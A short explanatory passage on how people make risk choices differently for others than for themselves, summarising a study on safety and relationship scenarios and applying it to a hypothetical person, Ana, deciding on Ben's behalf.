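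People may also choose differently for others than for themselves even when they don't expect others to want something different. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, participants read scenarios and either chose for a friend or predicted what the friend would choose. When physical safety was at stake, they chose more cautiously for others than for themselves, but predicted that others would take as much risk as they would, or more. In scenarios about relationships, they took more risk for others than for themselves. The researchers attribute these differences to social values, since people approve of caution about physical safety and of risk-taking in relationships.

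Ana can make the same comparison by writing down what she thinks Ben would choose before she decides. If she expects him to accept the risk of losing his shade but still wants to spare him from it, her reason is something other than his wishes. It may be a good reason, such as that the risk is not hers to impose, but she should check that she isn't just trying to avoid his complaints.
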